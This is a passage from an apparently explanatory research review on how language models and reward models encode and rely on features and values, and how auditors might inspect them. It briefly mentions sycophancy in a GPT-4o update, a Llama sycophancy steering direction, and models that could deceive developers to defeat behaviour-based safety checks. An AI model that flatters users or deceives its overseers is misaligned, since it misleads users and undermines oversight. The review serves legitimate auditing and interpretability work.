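and leaves everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged. They then counted how many answers changed.

In the first test, 1.5 percent of the answers changed. This test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. If it included every model, there were 70 answers, and about one changed. The second test used problems that at least ten models had solved, and kept those that the model under test had answered correctly. This left 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models. Between 3 and 7 percent of the answers changed, with an average of 5.5 percent.

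Usama and Chang call the information about correctness "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has hardly any effect. The ablation can't establish this because they report no comparison test that removes the same number of random directions. It is therefore unclear whether 5.5 percent is more than an arbitrary deletion would cause. They also chose problems that most models solve easily, where the answers are probably hard to change. Switching off a single attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, is a much cruder intervention, but it changed up to 63 percent of answers in one model, which shows that the answers could change.

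They may also have removed information that the model doesn't use to answer. Suppose a representation contains two entries, one that determines the model's answer and one that tracks how hard the problem is. A probe for correctness would rely on the second, because the model makes more mistakes on hard problems. Deleting that entry would change no answers, but we would learn nothing from this about the information the model does use to answer.

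### Readable information that models don't use

Other experiments are better evidence that a language model can contain information without using it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining six numbers to reach a target, backtracking from dead ends if needed. By the end of an attempt, probes separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

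The researchers then tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. The directions for correctness predicted success, but adding them did not reliably improve the answers. In tests on 256 problems, one set fixed five answers and spoiled four, and another fixed three and spoiled seven. Even directions optimised to make correct answers more likely gave no consistent improvement. Steering did change how long the attempts were and how often the model backtracked.

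*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) probed for the correct answer itself. In one test with about 50 candidate answers, a probe on the last layer recovered it in 73.9 percent of the trials the model got wrong. This is a clearer case than the probe for correctness, because the probe recovered the answer the model should have given.

Sometimes a direction affects a model's output in the opposite way from what a probe would suggest. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied five concepts in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They found directions along which text expressing a concept reliably scores higher, even though adding the direction makes the model express the concept less. Identifying these directions and reversing their signs improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

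Information about correctness can sometimes affect what a model says. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a direction that separates true answers from false ones, and steering along it shifted the rate of false statements by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. Their probes judged an answer already in the text, while Usama and Chang's predicted whether the model was about to succeed. The first kind of information is obviously useful for choosing what to say, but it is less clear how a model would use the second. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also found that the effect of steering varied widely among concepts, and that some concepts present in a model had no effect when steered.

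### What survives of the comparison

The best-supported result in Usama and Chang's study is that 83 of the 91 pairs of models had more similar representations, as measured by CKA, on problems they answered differently than on problems they answered alike. This result does not depend on where the decision begins or on what the ablation removed. CKA at these layers is therefore a poor guide to whether two models will agree.

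The study does not establish that the models weigh shared features differently, because it never changes one feature of a problem and compares how much each model's answer changes. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, compare only the directions that separate correct answers from incorrect ones, across 50 models. But they find these directions by fitting a classifier to frozen representations, and a model's own later layers may use different ones.

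Cárdenas Piepereit came closer by passing information from one model to another. A small trained network converted one model's middle-layer activations into those of a second. In three of the four pairs tested, the converted activations could be used to pick out the right question from 20 candidates 45 to 50 percent of the time. In the fourth, from Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5, the result was no better than guessing. For the three successful pairs, Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the converted activations while the second model was writing. This shifted the text towards the right question in only one pair, in 23.3 percent of trials, compared with none for a mismatched question. With 30 trials per pair this is modest evidence, but it again suggests that activations can be matched successfully without having the expected effect on the output.

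### The same units in two decisions

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information*, studied the step from representation to decision inside single networks. The preprint, from November 2026, gives a formula for how a small edit affects a choice between two answers. Let δ*H* be the change in a layer's representation caused by the edit. Let ℓ be the read-out gradient, which lists how much the gap between the two answers' scores would change for a small change in each unit. To a first approximation, the effect on that gap is

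τ = ℓ₁δ*H*₁ + ℓ₂δ*H*₂ + …

The change in representation depends on what the layer encodes, and the gradient depends on how the rest of the network uses it. For a small edit, τ measures what this report calls reliance. At any layer, the gradient depends on which two answers are compared. In the last layer of a bird classifier, it is the list of coefficients and is the same for every image, but at earlier layers it can vary with the input.

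As an example, suppose an edit changes two units by 0.2 and 0.1, and the network makes two decisions with different gradients:

| | Gradient | Contributions of the two units | Effect of the edit | Effect if unit 2 changes half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | (3, −4) | 0.6 and −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second decision | (−1, 5) | −0.2 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Unit 2 counteracts the edit's effect on the first decision and adds to its effect on the second. Weakening the unit's response therefore makes the first decision more sensitive to the edit and the second less sensitive.

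Shu found this pattern in ViT-B/16, an image classifier, by slightly altering the background texture of bird photographs. One group of 384 units opposed the background's effect on the choice between a coot and a brambling. Shu selected the group using one set of images, then reduced its response to the edit by 10 percent on 264 other images and measured two decisions in the same run of the network. The background's average effect on the first choice grew by 0.00019, while its effect on the choice between a black swan and a ruffed grouse shrank by 0.00011. Reducing the response of a second group, selected for the swan decision, had the opposite effects.

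These changes in raw output scores are tiny. The largest of the four, 0.0004, would change the odds between two classes by about 0.04 percent. The changes are also averages, and fewer than half of the images showed both shifts for either group. The possibility is unsurprising, since the plain network from the section on linear networks gave *a* different weights in its two outputs. Shu's experiment confirms that it happens in a trained network, so a unit can't be labelled as supporting or opposing a feature without naming the decision.

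### When the prompt changes the sign

Shu's language experiment kept even the two possible answers fixed. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, both very small by current standards. The prompts gave two named people attributes such as colours, then asked about one of them. Both models encoded whether the two attributes matched. Shu split a middle layer of each model into four blocks of units, and every block perfectly separated matching from non-matching cases on new pairs of names. Shu calls this "shared encoding", but the encoding is shared between parts of one network, not between networks.

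Shu then added a fixed direction for this relation to the activations, with the question presented in two ways, called Direct and Alias. Shu measured the result with a selection score, which compares the edit's effect on the answer when the question is about one person with its effect when the question is about the other. The table gives average scores over 52 pairs of names, in thousandths of a unit of raw output score.

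| Model | Answer words | Direct prompt | Alias prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Red or blue | +6.54 | −1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Orange or purple | +6.26 | −3.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Red or blue | +2.37 | +2.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Orange or purple | +2.32 | +0.12 |

In Qwen2.5, changing the prompt reversed the sign of the effect. The model still chose correctly between red and blue 81.7 percent of the time under the Alias prompt, so the reversal was not simply a failure to process the prompt. In Llama-3.2, the sign stayed the same, but the effect almost disappeared with orange and purple. So both models encode the relation, but the prompt alters its influence differently in each. The effect sizes are not directly comparable between the models because Shu estimated the direction separately in each.

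These effects are also small, changing the odds between the two answers by less than 1 percent. The two prompts differ in wording, length and the position of the question. Shu doesn't claim to know which of these differences matters, or that a change in the gradient at one point explains the reversal. Context can have larger effects on steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved 29 to 43 percent of test cases the opposite way from what was intended, depending on the type of prompt used to construct the steering direction. Some of this may be due to imprecise directions rather than real changes in what the model relies on.

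If reliance can change sign with the prompt, a single list of weights may not describe all of a language model's decisions. Averaging Qwen2.5's two red-or-blue results gives +2.39, which is wrong in size for one prompt and wrong in sign for the other. A fixed list could include a separate entry for each feature under each kind of prompt, but it would grow with every context that matters. An average is still a fair summary when reliance varies little between contexts, which researchers have to check for each feature.

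Variation across contexts also complicates comparisons between models. Two models might rank a pair of features differently under one prompt and identically under another. To attribute the difference to the models, an experimenter would have to test both in the same range of contexts and show that they differ from each other by more than each varies across those contexts.

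## Values in language models and reward models: a similar map, different rankings

Conflicts between values rarely have an agreed answer, so two models could rank values differently and both pass every test their developers set. In studies from 2025 and 2026, language models from two families related a large set of values to one another in similar ways. Reward models, which score responses to help train other models, ranked values differently depending on their base model, even after identical preference training. But these findings come from different models and measures, and another study found that ten language models make almost the same choices between values on average.

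### How researchers compute a value direction

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. Most are specific, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unsolicited moralising, or respecting a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns. The researchers studied four base models, two Olmo and two Qwen, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

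For each value, they wrote some system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that told a model to follow the value and others that told it to do the opposite. Each model then produced its own responses, and a separate language model filtered out those that were incoherent or ignored the instruction. The value direction at a given layer is

*v* = (average activation over supporting responses) − (average activation over opposing responses)

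If a layer had only two units, with averages of (3, 1) for supporting responses and (1, 1) for opposing ones, the direction would be the difference, (2, 0). Subtracting removes whatever the two sets of responses have in common, such as their topic.

Two models' directions lie in different activation spaces, so Liu and colleagues compared them indirectly. Within each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of value directions, which gives 2,145 similarities for 66 values. They then compared the rank order of these similarities between models, which is representational similarity analysis with values in place of inputs. The table shows an invented example with three values:

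| Pair of values | Similarity in model A | Similarity in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and brevity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Honesty and kindness | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Kindness and brevity | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Both models order the pairs identically, so the rank correlation is 1. The models share a "map" in this sense, but it doesn't show whether either would choose an honest reply over a kind one.

### How alike the maps are

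Liu and colleagues compared eight variants, two made from each base model. The rank correlation averaged 0.84 over the 28 pairs. Sorting their results by how closely the variants are related gives:

| Relation between the variants | Pairs | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 4 | 0.86 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Same family, different size | 8 | 0.86 | 0.79–0.93 |
| Different families | 16 | 0.83 | 0.75–0.90 |

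Variants of one base model were hardly more alike than models from different developers. Either all the models largely share one map, or the measurement method makes them look alike.

The agreement held up on a larger list of 266 values, where an Olmo model and a Qwen model had a correlation of 0.82. But when the researchers used each model's similarities to sort these values into four groups, the two groupings agreed only modestly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where chance gives 0 and identical groupings give 1. Small differences in similarity can move many values across a group boundary, so two models can group values quite differently even when their correlation is above 0.8.

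Liu and colleagues also tested whether the map has any connection with behaviour. They trained copies of each base model on one value at a time, then tested them on dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions. They used two training methods, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. If a model's support for some other value was *a* before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect on that value is

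(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if support rose
(*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if support fell

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

The more similar two value directions were before training, the more training on one value tended to raise support for the other. The rank correlation was 0.45 for the best methods based on activations, but only 0.05 for comparisons of the values' written definitions. No symmetric measure of similarity could score above about 0.89, because the effects of training are not symmetric. For example, training on honesty might change a model's kindness more than training on kindness changes its honesty. The map is related to behaviour, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks.

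The effects of training were also similar across base models. When any two base models were trained with the same method, their tables of effects had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.94. With different methods, the correlation was 0.58 to 0.69, so the method mattered more than the base model. Some of this agreement is expected because each method used the same training data for every base model, and the same language model judged the results.

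Similar effects also don't imply similar rankings. Suppose one model supports honesty in 80 percent of its dilemmas and another in 50 percent. If training closes half the gap to 100 percent in each, the first rises to 90 percent and the second to 75. The measured effect is identical, but the models still choose honesty at different rates.

### What shared prompts could contribute

All the models in the comparison received the same instructions, and their responses passed through the same filter. Instructions to pad or to avoid padding will change the length of a model's responses whatever its architecture. If the instructions for two values both lead to longer and more cautious text, those values will have similar directions in any model that encodes length and caution. The models' maps may therefore be similar partly because the instructions were the same.

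Prompting a model to prioritise a value can also add a component that is shared across values. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, computed two directions for each of the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include power, security and benevolence. The first came from responses to ordinary questions, and the second from responses written under an instruction to prioritise the value. They then subtracted the first direction from the second. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, whereas unrelated directions would average about 0.

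A common component of this kind could create agreement between models that have no real map in common. Suppose each value direction is the sum of a component of length *s* that all the values share and a component of length 1 that is specific to the value, with all these components perpendicular to one another. If *s* is 2 for some values and ½ for others, the cosine similarities are:

| Pair of values | Similarity |
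|---|---|
| Both with *s* = 2 | 0.8 |
| One with *s* = 2, one with *s* = ½ | 0.4 |
| Both with *s* = ½ | 0.2 |

If the same prompts produced the same *s* for each value in two models, both models would order the pairs identically, even though nothing specific to the values matched.

This probably doesn't explain all of the 0.84. In the method of Liu and colleagues, both the supporting and the opposing responses follow an instruction, so any general effect of being instructed should mostly cancel out. That effect can't cancel out in the method of Han and colleagues, who compared instructed responses with uninstructed ones. They also found that the part common to the instructed and uninstructed directions matched the main groupings of Schwartz's theory fairly well, while the differences between the two directions did not. So language models seem to have an internal structure of values beyond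 the effect of prompting.

Computing the directions from responses written without any instruction about values would give a cleaner comparison between models. Another control would be to run every model's responses through one fixed text encoder and compare the resulting maps. If those maps also correlated at about 0.84, similar text would be enough to explain the agreement. Until someone runs such tests, 0.84 is best read as agreement under common instructions and may overstate how similar the models' own maps are.

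### Reward models that prefer different words

To make a reward model, developers usually start from a language model and add a read-out, called a reward head, that produces a single number. They train it on comparisons in which a person or another model preferred one response to another. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, treats the probability that response *y*₁ to prompt *x* beats response *y*₂ as

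1 / (1 + exp( −[ *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) ] ))

where *r* is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score single words as answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had scored every token in a model's vocabulary this way and found that a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both models on the same comparisons.

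To see whether this was typical, Christian and colleagues examined ten leading public reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For these models they scored words from dictionaries that psychologists compiled, instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary lists words for *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

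When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. Models that scored certain words highly regardless of the question would not produce this reversal.

The differences were moderate, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen ranking from the group with the stronger preference would exceed one from the other group about 61 or 62 percent of the time. In an analysis of the full vocabulary for a smaller set of questions, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both groups therefore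 had more communion words than agency words at the top, and they differed mainly in how strongly they favoured communion.

Results for five moral categories were less consistent. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on questions about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, so they may reflect a preference for the words themselves rather than for what they stand for.

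The public models differ in size and developer as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion. To address this, Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference at earlier stages of training and found it in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

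They then compared more members of the two families. Given two language models with answer probabilities π₁ and π₂, one can treat the second as the result of training the first with the reward

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *c*(*x*) + β log( π₂(*y* | *x*) / π₁(*y* | *x*) )

where *c*(*x*) can be any number that depends only on the prompt, and β sets the scale. The raw logarithm exaggerates differences between very unlikely words. A word that drops from one in a million to one in a billion changes it ten times as much as one that drops from 60 to 30 percent. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. In all 21 comparisons of a Llama model with a Gemma model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the reward leading from Gemma to Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love". The gap tended to grow with model size.

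### Identical training on different base models

The strongest evidence that the difference comes from the base model is a controlled experiment. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, using two separate collections of comparisons. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and scored the full vocabulary with each saved version.

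With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models was widest at the start. It narrowed until about a third of the way through training as the two models moved towards each other, then stayed roughly constant. Training raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model came to score words such as "families" higher and words such as "accuracy" lower.

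More data reduced the final gap, and the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference between these two base models. Two other results suggest that this number is not a general threshold:

| Reward models | Comparisons | Gap between base models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma, standard training | 77,000 | Narrowed, then stayed constant |
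| Llama and Gemma, standard training | 106,000 | Largely offset |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma, standard training | 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, public models with a special penalty | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the others did not narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and may have widened. Another research group trained the models in the last row with a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. The penalty may also preserve the base model's preferences, so standard training on 630,000 comparisons might still remove the gap that persisted in these models.

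The experiment tracked the gap with a single question and used one training run for each combination of base model and dataset, so chance could have affected the size of any particular gap. But chance is unlikely to explain a difference that recurs in the public models, in the base models' word probabilities and across several amounts of data. One-word answers also differ greatly from the paragraphs that reward models usually score. The earlier work used an algorithm to search for longer answers and found similar preferences in them, though Christian and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

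A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model differ in every layer, so the experiment can't show where the difference in their rankings arises. The two base models may encode agency and communion differently, or they may encode them similarly but use them differently. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

### Ten reward heads on one language model

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) study reward models that all share the same representation, as the bird classifiers with retrained last layers did. They first trained a Gemma 2B reward model on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the language model, attached nine more reward heads, and trained all ten heads on the same data. Each head is a linear read-out of the same 2,048 numbers.

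The heads gave quite different rewards to the same response. On four test sets, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, the median variance across heads was above 3. The scores varied widely even for a correct answer to a question about who created Superman.

Much of this variance may not be disagreement in any useful sense. Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. Each prompt's zero point is therefore arbitrary. The constant *c*(*x*) in the formula from Christian and colleagues reflects the same freedom, and ranking words within one prompt, as they did, avoids the problem. Consider three heads that score two responses to a prompt:

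| | Response A | Response B | A − B | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Head 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| Head 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 98% |

Heads 1 and 2 agree perfectly, but the variance of their rewards for response A is 12.5. A linear head can acquire such an offset from any part of the representation that depends on the prompt but not on the response.

Banerjee and colleagues recognised this and also measured the variance of the difference between the accepted and rejected responses. This variance was also substantial, so offsets alone don't explain the results. But a difference can vary without changing sign. For example, heads 1 and 3 favour A by different margins, but both score it higher.

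Banerjee and colleagues report variances, but rankings depend on how often one head prefers response A and another prefers B. The same variance can imply different rates of disagreement. For example, if the heads' score differences for a pair of responses are normally distributed with a variance of 4 and an average of 4, about 2 percent of heads would prefer the response with the lower average score. If the average difference is 1, about 31 percent would. Heads with the same representation could therefore agree on nearly all clear cases and still often disagree on close ones.

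Part of the variance may also come from the heads' random starting values. The researchers trained the ten heads for only half a pass through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00001. With their optimizer, a coefficient would typically move by no more than about 0.01 over 2,060 steps, which is comparable to the random values such coefficients often start with. Longer training might bring the heads closer together where the comparisons are informative but leave their starting differences in place elsewhere, as in the example with *a* and *b*.

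The experiment shows that training can produce different reward functions from one fixed representation, but it does not connect the differences to particular values. Two heads might disagree because one puts more weight on honesty, or on length.

### Ten language models that choose alike

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against different rankings. The researchers collected 3,000 requests on Reddit for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, two language models wrote actions that expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers turned these into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four actions that expressed four different values.

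They tested ten models, five from US companies and five from Chinese ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. For each model, they calculated how often it chose each value and subtracted the 10 percent expected by chance, which gave a profile of ten numbers. The correlation between profiles was 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models.

Among 47 people who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this spread is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions. The researchers calculate that a person's rate of choosing a value could be off by up to 15 percentage points. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, so their profiles are far more precise. The models therefore probably do vary less than people, but the difference is smaller than these correlations suggest.

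The agreement was weaker when the models rated themselves on a standard questionnaire about values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average correlation with the other models was 0.70, while all pairs without Gemini were above 0.85. A model's questionnaire answers matched its choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32. The measured similarity between two models' values therefore depends on whether researchers use self-reports or choices.

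Four of the models also had to identify the action that best fitted a given value, and they were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. These models have a similar ability to recognise values and also make similar choices on average, which counts against the idea that models that recognise the same values usually rank them very differently.

### What an average over ten values can hide

A correlation between profiles doesn't measure how often two models choose the same action. Suppose two models each choose the four options with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, independently of each other. Over 15,000 questions, their profiles would be almost identical, but they would agree on only about 30 percent of the questions (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The real models probably agree much more often than this, but the profiles can't show how often.

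Two profiles can even have a correlation of 0.99 and rank different values first. Suppose one model's profile, in percentage points above or below chance, is

20, 15, 10, 0, −5, −8, −8, −8, −8, −8

and the other's is the same except that it starts with 17 and 18. The first model chooses the first value most often and the second model chooses the second, but their correlation is 0.992. The few values that are chosen most often dominate the result.

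Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the preferences are. In Huang and colleagues' data, the average profiles of the human participants and the models had a correlation of 0.99, yet people and models formed separate groups in another analysis. The researchers attribute the separation mainly to the models' stronger preferences.

That match with people may arise partly because the profiles reflect the quality of the advice as well as the values it expresses. In one dilemma, a father wants to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house, and the mother objects that he did not consult her. She could use her position as a parent to insist on being consulted, or she could propose a meeting with the father to clarify their agreement. Many advisers would choose the meeting simply because it is more likely to work. If actions written to express power are often poor advice, models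 will avoid them for that reason, and their profiles will agree even if the models would choose differently between equally good options.

The result still rules out large differences in these models' broad preferences when they give everyday advice. If one model had regularly chosen power where the others chose benevolence, its profile would have stood out. This is compatible with the moderate differences that Christian and colleagues measured in reward models with relatively little preference training. Huang and colleagues tested finished assistants, which developers had trained much further, and included one Llama model but no Gemma model. The extra training may have removed the inherited differences, or the profiles may be too coarse to reveal them.

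### The missing measurement

None of these studies shows that a single set of models shares the same value features but relies on them differently. Liu and colleagues used 66 specific behaviours to compare maps of values in Olmo and Qwen language models. Christian and colleagues used words for a few broad concepts to compare rankings in reward models based mainly on Llama and Gemma. Because Liu and colleagues tested neither Llama nor Gemma, the two studies together don't show that Llama and Gemma have the same map and differ only in their rankings.

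Banerjee and colleagues come closest in one respect, because their ten heads share exactly the same representation, but they did not identify any value features in it. Liu and colleagues already have much of what a combined study would need, because their method calculates how strongly each model supports each value before any training on single values. They could compare both the maps and these starting levels between models.

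The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could first compute directions for agency and communion in both models and check that each direction identifies the same responses in both. The experimenter could then write pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ in only one of these values and measure the change in reward. If the Llama-based model's reward rose by 3 for agency and 2 for communion, and the Gemma-based model's rose by 1 and 2, the ratios of agency to communion would be 1.5 and 0.5. Comparing ratios removes differences in the overall scale of the rewards, and using pairs with the same prompt removes the arbitrary zero point. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the difference between base models exceeds the variation between runs.

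## Which level an auditor of values should inspect

An auditor who wants to know how a system ranks values could inspect it at four levels: which value features it encodes, how strongly each feature moves its decisions, what it chooses when values conflict, and how much all of this varies across training runs. Choices are the best place to start, because "values" here means how a system ranks considerations when they conflict. But they cover only the situations the auditor tests, and they describe a single trained model. The other levels can help fill these gaps, though each requires more access than the ability to send prompts.

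| Level | What an auditor can learn | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Whether a model encodes honesty or kindness at all | Internal activations |
| Reliance | How much a decision changes with a reply's honesty | Activations that the auditor can edit while the model runs |
| Choices | Whether honesty or kindness prevails in the cases tested | Prompts and responses |
| Retraining | Which findings would recur in another training run | Several trained models, or the means to train them |

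### Features that only one model has

The main argument for comparing features is that auditors can't write a test for a difference they haven't thought of. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this argument in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) and suggest that comparing features might have caught the excessive flattery in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues add that safety measures based on behaviour can fail against a model that deceives its developers.

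A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that works on two models at once. It takes both models' activations for the same text, *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ, turns them into a single list of feature values *z*, and rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Leaving out constants,

*z* = σ( ½(*E*ₐ*h*ₐ + *E*ᵦ*h*ᵦ) )
*ĥ*ₐ = *D*ₐ*z*
*ĥ*ᵦ = *D*ᵦ*z*

where *E* and *D* are the encoders and decoders, and σ sets most entries to zero. Each feature therefore has one value but two directions, *d*ₐ in the first model and *d*ᵦ in the second, so the auditor doesn't have to match features afterwards. The *relative decoder norm* compares the lengths of the two directions:

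*R* = ‖*d*ₐ‖ / ( ‖*d*ₐ‖ + ‖*d*ᵦ‖ )

An *R* of 1 means the feature helps rebuild only the first model, 0 means only the second, and 0.5 means it contributes equally to both.

Ordinary crosscoders favour features with an *R* near 0.5, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The features exclusive to Qwen included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and those exclusive to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature could switch censorship and pro-government answers on or off. Adding the Llama feature made Llama assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable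 effect.

How many exclusive features a crosscoder finds depends partly on its design. In simulations with known features, the reserved dictionary recovered more of the truly exclusive ones but generally produced more false positives, including shared features that it labelled as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where a missed feature does more harm than a false alarm. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that ordinary crosscoders make the opposite error, overestimating how much two models share when their activations differ substantially. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a tool for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, where the changes can be very small. In a check with no meaningful difference to find, all the tool's scores for non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506.

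A crosscoder would probably miss a feature that both models have but weigh differently. It is trained only to reconstruct activations, so the read-out after the chosen layer has no effect on it. If the *a* and *b* models from the first example differed only in their read-outs, every feature would have an *R* of 0.5. *R* can also be uneven when both models rely on a feature equally. The averaging model and its rescaled copy rely equally on *a*, but the copy stores 2*a*, so *R* would be ⅔ in the copy's favour.

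The shared features could still help an auditor measure reliance, because each one supplies a pair of matching directions, one in each model. The auditor could edit both models along these directions and compare how much their decisions change. Jiralerspong and Bricken did something similar when they used the shared features to translate a sycophancy direction from Llama into Qwen. Steering with it made both models flatter the user in much the same way. They were checking that the crosscoder had aligned the two models, and did not compare how heavily each model relied on the feature.

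Listing a model's features may become easier, but even a complete list would not show how the model weights them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports on an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who estimates that about 70 percent of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of that model's neurons. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate of roughly 90 percent for Qwen3-32B and attributes the earlier confusion mostly to fixable problems, not superposition. Mowshowitz calls the work important but notes that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

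### How strongly a value moves a decision

The attraction of measuring reliance is that a good measurement can predict decisions in cases nobody has tested.

The usual tools are steering, which adds a value direction to the activations, and ablation, which removes it. If an activation is (3, 4) and the value direction is (1, 0), steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). The auditor makes the same edit in many conversations and records how much it changes the odds of choosing one reply over another. Ablation tests whether the decision depends on the component along the direction, and steering tests how the decision changes as that component increases or decreases. Edits along random directions provide a baseline, since any large enough edit will change some decisions.

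A strong edit can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so its response may be weak evidence of its ordinary behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for trusting an explanation of a model. The model's training must have covered the kind of edit involved, and the explanation must correctly predict an edit's effect before anyone makes it. Ordinary language models aren't guaranteed to meet the first condition. The auditor also has to repeat the measurement in different contexts, because the effect of a direction can change sign with the prompt.

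A more ambitious approach is to show that a network follows a particular decision procedure. An auditor might propose that a model scores each reply for honesty and for kindness, and considers kindness only if the replies are about equally honest. The auditor fits an *alignment map* that assigns each step of the procedure to part of the network's activity. The auditor then runs the network on one input, replaces the part assigned to honesty with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. The share of swaps with the predicted result is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

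This test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations and, in effect, carry out the algorithm. In one experiment, the task was to identify the person who receives something in a sentence. Maps reached 100 percent accuracy even on language models with random parameters, which can't do this task.

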